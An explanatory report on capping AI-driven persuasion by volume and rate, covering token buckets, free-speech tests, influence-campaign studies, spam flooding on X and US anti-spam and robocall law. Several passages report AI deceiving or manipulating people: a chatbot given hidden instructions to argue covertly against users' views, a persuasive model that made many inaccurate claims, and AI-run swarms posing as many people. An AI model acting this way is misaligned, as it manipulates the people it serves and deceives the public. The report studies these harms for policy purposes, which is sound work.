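# Regulating AI influence by volume and rate instead of by content

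## What is limited when volume is regulated instead of content?

Volume rules limit how much a person, organisation, account or machine may send, post, spread or generate, whatever the messages say. They are one of two broad ways to restrain mass persuasion. The other is to judge each message and remove, label or punish those that are false or manipulative. American cities commonly cap the number of protesters at a site or the noise they may make there, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Time, Place and Manner Restrictions* describes. Laws against junk email and automated phone calls extended limits on volume to electronic media, and such limits can now be applied to generative AI.

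### Why count messages instead of judging them?

Covert persuasion used to need staff to write posts, run accounts and answer replies. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limited human-run campaigns through cost and pace. Language models remove much of the expense. The paper predicts AI swarms, in which many AI-run accounts with lasting identities coordinate towards one goal while varying what they say, and suggests that a single operator could run thousands of these accounts. It also warns of a cruder threat, cheap AI spam that fills people's feeds until human conversation becomes hard to find. Such flooding works by drowning out other messages, so none of its own messages needs to persuade anyone.

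Judging messages one at a time has trouble keeping up with their spread. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them, is well studied because X publishes the data. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts waited a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours for their first helpful note. Earlier studies summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that notes tended to appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement was over, and that X never showed a note on 91% of the posts for which at least one had been proposed.

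X has let AI systems write Community Notes since July 2025, but faster writing removes only part of the delay. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that people took a median of six to seven hours to write a note on a health post, and raters took about as long again to reach a verdict. Raters found only 10.1% of those notes helpful. A platform can use its own software to decide on a post in seconds.

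Speed does not settle who should decide what is true. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination and false identity, partly so that nobody has to act as a central arbiter of truth. They concede that professional fact-checkers are accurate and consistent, so the problem is less the quality of the verdicts than the authority to impose them. Some writers distrust even mild government measures. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument that the law should never require labels on AI-generated political content, because officials could abuse the power. Content rules can also miss a swarm. A thousand accounts that each voice a plausible opinion need not break any of these rules, because the deception lies in the number of accounts.

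*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that US courts would probably strike down laws on content moderation, because the Constitution protects a platform's editorial choices, and that AI-generated speech is unlikely to fall within the existing exceptions to free-speech protection. A rule that only counts messages might avoid these obstacles, which is much of its appeal to lawyers.

### Five things a rule can count

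Volume rules differ most in their unit of counting, and the unit largely settles who is in a position to apply them.

- Messages per sender. X caps the number of posts an account may make in a day. Telephone networks do something similar for bulk texts: T-Mobile caps how many a registered business may send to its subscribers each day.
- Messages per recipient. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, lets a charity or pollster place at most three prerecorded calls to the same home line in any 30 days unless the household has agreed to more. Legislatures and regulators are the usual authors of such rules.
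- Spread per item. On WhatsApp, a message that people have already forwarded five or more times can go to only one chat at a time, a limit that Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, use as an example of deliberate friction. The platform applies it.
- Output per model user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a maximum on the text that each customer organisation may draw from a model per minute. Only the AI company, or someone else who hosts the model, can apply an inference quota of this sort.
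- Accounts per person. Facebook allows each person one personal account. A platform can write this into its terms, and a legislature could require it, but either would need some way to tell people apart.

A per-sender cap limits each account separately, so a person with a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as much. Computer scientists call this evasion a Sybil attack. The usual answer is a per-identity cap, which counts everything one verified person or organisation sends from all of its accounts. Limiting messages then depends on limiting identities. Rules about recipients have a similar gap, since the telephone rule counts only one caller's calls to one line, and a household could still get three calls each from fifty callers. A limit on the total each recipient receives would close this gap, but senders would then have to compete for places within it.

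A spread limit applies to the item instead of the speaker, so it restricts a rumour that ten thousand people pass along, which a cap per sender would miss. It does little about ten thousand differently worded messages that are each passed along only a few times.

Some limits that look like volume rules are content rules. To enforce a maximum of ten election posts a day, someone must first decide which posts concern elections, which is a judgement about content.

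### How a rate limit works

A rate limit is a maximum number of actions per unit of time. Systems usually enforce one with a token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers also use to control data traffic, rather than the more obvious method of counting actions and resetting the count at midnight. Each sender has an imaginary bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills at a steady r tokens per second. Every action spends one token. The system refuses an action if the bucket holds less than one token, and discards tokens that arrive when the bucket is full.

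Over any period of t seconds, then, a sender can act at most

B + r × t

times, since the bucket holds no more than B tokens at the start and only r × t more can arrive. B sets the largest burst. Over a long period the r × t part dominates and the average rate cannot stay above r.

A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at one a minute has r = 1/60. A football fan who has been silent all morning starts with a full bucket and writes 15 posts in five minutes. She uses 15 tokens, regains about 5 and finishes with 10, so she never reaches the limit. A bot on the same platform tries to post once a second. Its first 20 posts go through in 20 seconds and empty the bucket, and then only one post a minute gets through. In the first hour, the bot makes 3,600 attempts and at most 20 + 60 = 80 succeed, about 2%. Over a whole day, at most 1,460 of its 86,400 attempts succeed.

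A plain daily quota of 1,460 posts would allow the same total as the bucket but would not spread the posts across the day. The bot could use up the quota in under 25 minutes, whenever its operator chose, and by starting shortly before midnight it could send two days' worth in under an hour.

The system's operator still has to choose what happens to an action attempted when the bucket is empty. The simplest option is to refuse it. The system can also hold a post until a token arrives, or publish it at once but rank it lower, which makes the limit on posting closer to a limit on reach.

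Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the company's quotas, which are enforced with token buckets. In the lowest standard tier, an organisation may generate 400,000 output tokens a minute with the model Claude Opus 5.5. These tokens are fragments of text, different from the tokens in a token bucket, and average about three quarters of an English word. The limit therefore allows around 300,000 words, or 6,000 posts of fifty words each, every minute. The tier also has a spending cap of $500 a month, which a customer writing at that pace would reach long before the month ended. Anthropic says it sets limits to prevent misuse and manage capacity, and a ceiling this high leaves room for large legitimate customers.

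The effect of a limit depends on who the bucket is assigned to. Anthropic applies one set of limits to a whole organisation. If a platform instead gives each account its own bucket, an operator with 1,000 accounts can publish 80,000 posts in the first hour of the example above without any of them breaking a rule.

### Content-neutral laws and the Ward test

The First Amendment's protection of free speech generally constrains only the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). X and Anthropic may therefore set whatever caps they like without violating it. A statute imposing the same cap would have to survive court review, and how strict that review is depends mainly on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral.

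A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, and courts look first at the law's wording. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned an Arizona town that restricted signs giving directions to events far more tightly than political signs. The town said it cared only about appearance and traffic safety, but the Supreme Court held the ordinance content-based because its categories, as written, depended on what a sign said. The Court relaxed this approach slightly in 2022, when it considered an Austin ordinance that treated signs differently according to whether they stood on the premises of the business they advertised. It held the ordinance content-neutral even though an official might have to read a sign to apply it.

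A content-neutral law needs a neutral purpose as well as neutral wording. Frischmann and Benesch class WhatsApp's forwarding limit as content-neutral because it applies to every message, but they also give reducing misinformation as one of its purposes. If a legislature copied the limit and gave that reason, opponents could argue that the law targeted particular messages. Reducing congestion or unwanted intrusion would be a safer reason.

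Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do, and it rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026 that such laws are presumptively unconstitutional. According to SCOTUSblog, eight of the nine justices sided with a counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy and sent the case back to the lower courts for stricter review.

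Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to most restrictions on advertising. Under this test, the government's interest need only be important or substantial, and the law may restrict somewhat more speech than the least restrictive alternative would. Frischmann and Benesch quote the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick as saying that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and calls intermediate scrutiny a high bar too, but says laws pass it more often than strict scrutiny.

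Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about the time, place or manner of speech using a test from the Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Rock Against Racism held yearly concerts at a bandshell in New York's Central Park, and neighbours and other park users complained of the noise. The city responded by requiring every performer to use the city's sound system and technician, and the group sued. The Court upheld the requirement and set three conditions. The rule must be justified without reference to the content of the speech, which was true here because the city objected to the loudness of the music, not its message. It must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, meaning that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule and that the rule is not substantially broader than necessary. And it must leave open ample other channels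 for the message.

The reasoning in *Ward* fits posting limits well, but not perfectly. The city's rule limited loudness, and the Court found that performers still had adequate channels partly because the rule did not otherwise affect the quantity of expression. A cap of 50 posts a day reduces quantity by design. A cap could also fail the requirement that speakers have adequate other channels, because the Court has shown special concern for cheap means of communication, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes, and few are cheaper than posting online. In favor of caps, the Court in *Ward* considered it unimportant that quieter concerts might reach fewer people.

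Whether a volume rule is lawful depends partly on whether it works. According to the Congressional Research Service, when a law restricts speech to prevent a harm, the government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will contribute materially to reducing it. If a swarm's operator could escape a cap by opening more accounts while ordinary users stayed bound by it, the cap would be weak policy, and the government would struggle to defend it in court.

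## Does more output mean more influence?

A limit on quantity can prevent only the harm that quantity causes. For a campaign that aims to change opinions, the total effect is roughly

number of posts × views per post × change of opinion per view

and a cap on posting directly lowers only the first number. If almost nobody sees the extra posts, or if seeing them changes nothing, the cap achieves little.

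*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on digital campaigns, argues that the number of views varies far more than persuasiveness does. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This is a good reason to limit reach but a weaker reason to limit posting, because a sender can publish a great deal that nobody reads.

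### The Russian campaign of 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that impersonated Americans before the 2016 US presidential election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people produced the content, with almost 1,000 items a week at the campaign's height, and it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users.

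Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether this material affected the people who received it on Twitter (now X). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, again shortly before the election and once more after it. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed, and used Twitter's records to identify posts from foreign influence campaigns.

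In the last month before the election, respondents' timelines contained on average about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most respondents had far fewer than 4, since 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans, and so probably favoured Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

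Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines changed their minds more. They found no meaningful relationship between this exposure and views on eight election issues, polarisation or votes. They estimated a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

The finding is limited because the study did not randomly assign exposure to the posts, users may not have read every post in their timelines, and the data covered only Twitter. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary in the sample), so smaller effects are possible. They also suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it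 had worked, which would weaken trust in elections.

By election day, 75–80% of the respondents' exposure had come through retweets by ordinary users they followed. Just 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the campaign's content in the respondents' timelines. A cap on posting would have made little difference unless it restrained those few accounts, while a limit on retweets would have acted on the main way the content reached people.

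### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of staff. A later Russian operation automated much of the writing for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda*.

Until 20 September of that year, the site copied articles, largely from the right-wing outlet The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the switch partly because some articles were published with the model's notes still attached, including one about favouring Republicans over Democrats.

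Daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous level, even compared with the site's busier months before the switch, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues compared persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim, with no significant difference between the two, and readers found the site equally credible.

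AI therefore gave the operators more articles without a measurable loss of quality. Whether it gave them more influence is less clear, because Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the extra articles, and something else in the operation may have changed at the same time. Most of the articles probably served as cover for the over a dozen invented stories that the operation laundered through the site. One of these, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, was repeated on social media by tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress. The site averaged about 94 articles a day over the whole period, which helped it pass for a working newsroom. A strict limit on volume would have prevented that, but almost any limit would still have left room for the false stories.

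### One conversation can be enough

Articles and posts are less persuasive than conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In three studies with 76,977 British adults, participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive than the message in one study and 52% more persuasive in another.

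The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Across the conditions, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

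So quantity does matter inside a conversation, and a follow-up experiment tested this directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who were offered cash prizes and paid to prepare. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had by then trained against it.

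A limit on words per reply removed the AI's whole advantage over the trained debaters, which seems to support volume rules. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as the debaters, who had moved opinion by 9.7 points, and software can hold many conversations at once.

A cap on total output would have to be very low to interfere with conversations like those in the 2026 experiments. A typical one had six exchanges, so at full length the AI wrote fewer than 1,800 words. Anthropic's lowest standard quota would allow about 170 such conversations every minute until the customer reached its monthly spending limit.

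Conversations can change behaviour too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour in large experiments, and in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. However, the participants were in paid studies, and outside them people have to choose to spend ten minutes discussing an issue such as housing policy with an AI.

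In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and, after a month of ordinary use, divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot over the same period, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

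The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 point, respectively. Eady and colleagues would have missed an effect as small as the covert one, because their tests could rule out only effects above 0.2.

The experiment mainly shows how hard it is for a chatbot to bring up a political topic unprompted, and it does not prove that repetition fails. The covert group held 92,308 conversations, but 40% of its members never encountered the topic, and on average the chatbot raised it with each person only two or three times. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts more generally that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in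 public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

### Repetition and the number of voices

There is better evidence that repetition affects what people believe. In what psychologists call the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, campaigns exploit this effect by having many accounts post identical text, known as copypasta. Platforms can easily find identical text, but an operator can avoid posting it by using a language model to reword the claim each time.

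Repetition does not always help the sender. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports on a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for climate policies among people who trusted scientists, but among those who distrusted scientific authority it made the messages more tiring to read and reduced support. A campaign that wants to motivate its own side may therefore gain more from volume than one that wants to convert opponents.

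It is harder to establish whether the effects of repeated exposures add up. In the 2025 conversation experiments, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If opinions drift back like this, a campaigner has to keep reaching the same people to maintain the effect, so volume starts to matter.

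In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues tried to measure such accumulation with news articles about legalising marijuana. Their survey began with 7,393 people and questioned them up to three times, a week apart. They found that the effect of a short article or video could last a week, but concluded that detecting a cumulative effect would take an unrealistic number of participants. Most of the earlier studies they review found that a second exposure adds less than the first, or nothing. A government that defends a cap as protection against cumulative persuasion would therefore have little experimental evidence to offer.

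The number of apparent speakers has a separate effect on persuasion. In an experiment described in *Is Two Better than One* (2019), three strong arguments persuaded people more when they came from three different people than when they came from one. With weak arguments, three sources persuaded less than one. Language models can now write a strong argument for almost any position, which suggests that AI swarms could be persuasive.

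Making three arguments takes few messages. An operator can look like three people, or three hundred, by adding identities that each post only once a day. Only a cap on the number of identities an operator can use would restrain this.

### Flooding and the search results that spam buried

*Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a clear case of flooding on X. X is officially inaccessible in mainland China, but people there reach it through private networks, and they and Chinese speakers abroad use it to discuss news that domestic platforms censor. On 13 May 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a Chinese spy who had worked in Australia. X searches for "Australia" in Chinese that day returned mostly advertisements from automated accounts. DFRLab found more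 than a thousand such accounts in mid-May searches and thought the real number was far higher.

The accounts were selling sports betting and sexual services, and used place names because customers search for them. Similar spam had drowned out posts about protests in China against the zero-COVID policy in late 2022, and several researchers suspected the Chinese government was behind it. DFRLab thinks the spammers wanted customers and hid the protests by accident, though news of the protests was just as hard to find either way. It found that no account advertised both betting and sex, which suggests many separate operators.

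Small reductions in spam do little when bots write most of the posts. Suppose people write 50 genuine posts an hour that mention a city, bots write 950, and search lists the newest first. A page of 20 results then holds one genuine post on average. Halving the spam raises this to about two. A limit would have to remove about 95% of the spam to make half of the results genuine. DFRLab adds that even a single bot can make a search term unusable, so a cap would need to be strict for each account and hard to evade by buying more accounts, which cost less than fifty cents each.

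*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that little of this activity is political. It examined posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026, and found many accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. It treated an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used wordings that several accounts had posted and at least one had posted repeatedly. This gave 734,173 accounts and about 495 million posts, or about 675 per account. The accounts typically lasted about 1.8 days from first post to last, and X had suspended almost 97% of them by the time the researchers checked.

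Political claims made up 0.038% of the posts, so a rule against political falsehoods would miss nearly all of them. About 30% carried no recoverable message, and 23% offered ways to make money or were outright scams. Most of the rest were everyday remarks, praise and good wishes. A language model classified the posts and agreed only moderately with human coders, but using the human labels would have put the political share at 0.035%.

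The large number of posts also drew little attention from outside the network. In the largest chains of replies and reposts, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts, although posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary drew around 40% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language population. Reactions are a poor measure of flooding, however, because spam can push a genuine post off the page even if nobody replies to the spam.

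Ichikawa and colleagues therefore checked more directly whether coordinated posts were meant to bury news. In November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, coordinated activity surged. Posts meant to bury news of the attack should have contained words that people would search for, but only 3 of the 207,534 text posts from coordinated accounts mentioned it. Adding the names of the city and an airshow held there to the search raised the count to only about 150, compared with about 2,050 posts from ordinary Chinese-language users. Words about X's payments to users were seven times as common in the coordinated posts as in the ordinary ones, and X had changed its payment rules the same week. The timing suggests that the spammers were after money, though the researchers call their findings about this surge tentative.

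The study covers only the X traffic that the company labelled Japanese, so it cannot show that Chinese-language searches elsewhere were clear. Its method also depends on repeated wording, so it would have missed a network that used AI to vary its text.

### Publishing for machines

Some bulk publishing seems intended for few human readers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. One suspected aim is to get the material into AI companies' training data, or into the pages that chatbots retrieve when they search the web. Osmanović Thunström, a researcher, described the weakness to the fact-checking network SEE Check: "If something is repeated enough in the data, it will become a fact."

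For well-covered subjects, the quotation overstates the case, because thousands of copies of a false claim would still compete with many accurate pages. On an obscure subject, a few dozen pages could be most of what a search returns. Volume therefore matters relative to how much else has been published on the subject, as it did in the search results on X.

No platform stands between a website and a crawler, so there is no one to enforce a posting limit. AI companies and search engines could instead limit how much they take from one publisher, or count copies of an article once. A publisher with hundreds of domain names could get around the first method unless someone linked the domains, and rewriting the copies with AI would weaken the second.

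### Which harms grow with volume

The table sorts these harms by how far they depend on quantity, and gives the count that a limit would need to restrict.

| Harm | Does it grow with volume? | What a limit would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Burying genuine posts in search results | Yes, relative to the number of genuine posts | Posts per sender, across all accounts |
| Filling AI training data or web searches with a claim | Probably, most of all on obscure subjects | Pages per publisher |
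| Belief through repetition | At first, with smaller gains later and sometimes a backlash | Messages per recipient |
| False appearance of wide support | With the number of apparent people more than the number of messages | Accounts per person |
| Persuasion in a long conversation | Not for the individual, though the number of people affected grows | Conversations per operator |
| One invented story that spreads widely | No, since a single post can start it | Shares per item |

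Harassment falls between these categories. In June 2024, accounts on X sent the Chinese blogger known as Teacher Li death threats and images of animal cruelty, and soon afterwards other accounts did much the same to the journalist Vicky Xu, who had reported on forced labour in Xinjiang. DFRLab thinks the attackers probably bought the accounts from commercial dealers. Hundreds of such messages can drive a person off a platform when one might not, so a cap on how many messages strangers can send to one recipient would help. But even a single death threat is unlawful in many countries, and stopping it requires someone to read it.

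## What do anti-spam and robocall laws limit, and did they work?

Congress passed two main laws against junk email and robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or synthetic voice). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) covers robocalls, and the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers email. Neither sets a general limit on how many messages anyone may send. Most of their requirements depend instead on factors such as whether the sender hid its identity or whether the recipient agreed to the call. Numerical caps appear in narrower rules, most of which regulators wrote.

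### CAN-SPAM and the honest bulk sender

In the findings that open the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, Congress said that unsolicited commercial email had grown from an estimated 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half. It feared that wanted messages would be "lost, overlooked, or discarded" among the unwanted ones.

Even so, a business may send as much email as it likes if it is honest and stops when asked. The Act's main rules cover commercial email, whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. The sender may not falsify the header (the "from" line and routing information) or use a misleading subject line. It must also label the message as an advertisement, include a working way to opt out, and stop within ten business days after a recipient opts out. The sender does not need permission to start, so it can keep emailing everyone on its list who has not opted out. California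 had passed a stricter law requiring consent in advance, but the federal Act overrode it before it took effect.

These rules don't cover email about politics or public affairs unless its primary purpose is commercial. An AI swarm could email every voter about a referendum without violating the rules, however many messages it sent.

The criminal part of the Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011), covers five kinds of deception, including hijacking someone else's computer to send email and falsifying headers. Each is a crime only if it involves "multiple" commercial emails, which means more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The basic maximum sentence is one year in prison, rising to three years if the volume exceeds 2,500 in 24 hours, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year.

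The three periods work together much like the two settings of a token bucket. A spammer who sends 100 emails every day never crosses the daily threshold but crosses the monthly one on the eleventh day. To stay below the yearly threshold, the spammer would have to average no more than 27 a day. These thresholds do not limit honest senders, because volume only helps determine whether a deception is a crime and how severe the penalty can be.

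One of the five offences is to register five or more email or online user accounts, or two or more domain names, under a materially false identity and then send multiple commercial emails from them. With 20 or more false accounts, the maximum sentence is three years. Congress therefore legislated against a form of Sybil attack in 2003. But the offence requires commercial email, so a person who used 500 false accounts to post political comments would not commit it.

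Individual recipients cannot sue under the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), other public authorities and internet providers enforce it. PolicyRisk, a reference site, lists a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation in 2026.

### The TCPA and the price of each call

The TCPA's limits depend on whether the recipient has consented and what technology the caller uses. The FCC's current rules, published in the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, require a caller to have the recipient's consent before calling a mobile phone with an automatic dialling system (autodialler) or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Sales calls of this kind generally need written consent, and recorded sales calls to home lines need it too.

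Even one recorded call to a mobile phone without consent is a violation. A call centre whose staff dial by hand could make a million calls without breaking this rule, though sales calls would still have to respect the national do-not-call list. Under the list's rules, people can sue only after receiving more than one unlawful call from the same company within 12 months.

Unlike CAN-SPAM, the TCPA lets recipients sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple the amount if the violation was deliberate. Ten thousand unlawful calls expose the caller to at least $5 million in damages. The damages rise with the number of calls but don't cap it, and they deter only callers whom someone can identify and force to pay.

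Robocall law can punish a deceptive campaign without judging its message. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a case from the 2020 election. Two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million, or $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls, for calling mobile phones with a recorded voice without consent, so it did not need to prove that the warning was false. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, for which the content did matter.

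### Where the law sets a number

Most of the caps below restrict calls that the law would otherwise allow without consent.

| Caller | What the rule counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial callers, charities and businesses that are not selling, using a recorded or artificial voice | Calls from one caller to one home line | 3 in any 30 days |
| Health-care providers using such a voice | Calls to one patient's home line | 1 a day and 3 a week |
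| Parcel companies notifying mobile phones | Messages per parcel | Usually 1, with up to 2 more if a signature is needed |
| Telemarketers | Share of answered calls that reach no salesperson | 3% over 30 days |
| Debt collectors | Calls to one person about one debt | 7 in 7 days |
| Telemarketers in Florida | Sales calls to one person on the same subject | 3 in 24 hours |

The limit on recorded calls to home lines is the closest precedent for capping political speech by quantity, because it covers campaigns, pollsters and advocacy groups. Previously, those callers could play recorded messages to a household without consent as often as they liked. The TRACED Act, an anti-robocall law that Congress passed in 2019, required the FCC to limit how many such calls one caller could make to one recipient. The FCC (2021) set the limit at three a month, reasoning that this gave callers several opportunities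 to deliver their message. Compliance became mandatory in July 2023.

The rule allows "no more than three calls within any consecutive 30-day period". A caller therefore cannot make three calls on 31 January and three more on 1 February, which a quota that reset each month would allow. Over a year, one caller can make at most 39 calls to a line without consent.

Other FCC exemptions limit the length of calls and texts as well as their number. A parcel notification should generally last no more than a minute as a call, or 160 characters as a text. This matters for AI because experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on length and pace greatly reduced a chatbot's persuasive advantage. But a regulator has to check that a parcel notification contains no advertising, so this cap is partly a content rule.

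The 3% limit on abandoned calls exists because predictive diallers ring several numbers for each available salesperson, expecting most people not to answer. If more people answer than there are salespeople free, some hear silence. The FCC counts a call as abandoned if no salesperson comes on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. Because the limit is a proportion, it does not cap the total number of abandoned calls. A campaign that reaches a million people may abandon 30,000 calls, and one that reaches ten million may abandon 300,000.

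AI removes much of the reason for the limit on abandoned calls, since a synthetic voice is always available. Under the existing rule, a call with a recorded or artificial sales message does not count as abandoned if the recipient has consented in writing and the message starts within two seconds. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, the FCC was considering in October 2025 whether to delete the limit. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025) reports that in the final text the FCC instead asked whether changes since 2003 had made the limit unnecessary and whether removing it would harm consumers.

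The debt-collection limit comes from a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulation that took effect in November 2021. A collector who calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt is presumed to be harassing the debtor, but can try to prove otherwise. The collector must also normally wait seven days after a phone conversation before calling again. Because the limit applies to each debt separately, a person with three debts could still receive 21 calls in a week.

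Florida's limit is harder to evade because it is in effect a per-identity cap, counting calls from the same seller whatever number they come from. But it applies only to calls on the same subject, so enforcers have to compare what the callers said. Oklahoma and Maryland have adopted similar limits.

### AI voices and the person who presses "send"

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice suggested they skip the state's primary. The following month, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA. Callers therefore need consent to use them, with the same exceptions as for recordings. For example, a political group may still make up to three AI-voice calls a month to a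 home line without consent.

The TCPA's consent rule for artificial voices applies even if a live person controls the voice during the call (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024). This closes a loophole for voice calls, but the FCC's ruling does not require consent to use AI to write text (Squire Patton Boggs, *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA*, 2024).

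The FCC treats text messages as calls, but because they have no voice, the consent rule for mobile phones usually covers them only if the sender uses an autodialler. The Supreme Court defined that term narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received texts warning him of logins to one. He argued that Facebook's system was an autodialler because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. The Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that an autodialler must be able to store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Most bulk senders, including political campaigns, instead work from lists of people they have chosen.

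Campaigns had already found a way round the autodialler rule. In peer-to-peer texting, software loads a phone number and a prewritten message, and a volunteer presses "send" for each text. The FCC ruled in 2020 that such a system is not an autodialler if a person has to send every message, and that the number of people it reaches is irrelevant. At one text every three seconds, fifty volunteers working eight hours could send 480,000 texts without triggering the rule.

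After *Duguid*, a campaign that texts its own list generally does not need volunteers to press send. The law's trigger had been a proxy for volume, on the assumption that only a machine could contact so many people, and it stopped working once people and software could send messages together. A rule that counted messages would have covered the campaign regardless of who pressed send.

The FCC's rulings carry less weight than they did in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing TCPA lawsuits must interpret the law themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not being bound by it. Trial courts disagreed in 2025 on whether a text counts as a telephone call under the do-not-call provision. The FCC's ruling on AI voices is probably safer, because a synthetic voice is artificial in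 the ordinary sense. The three-call cap is probably safer still, because Congress specifically told the FCC to set a limit.

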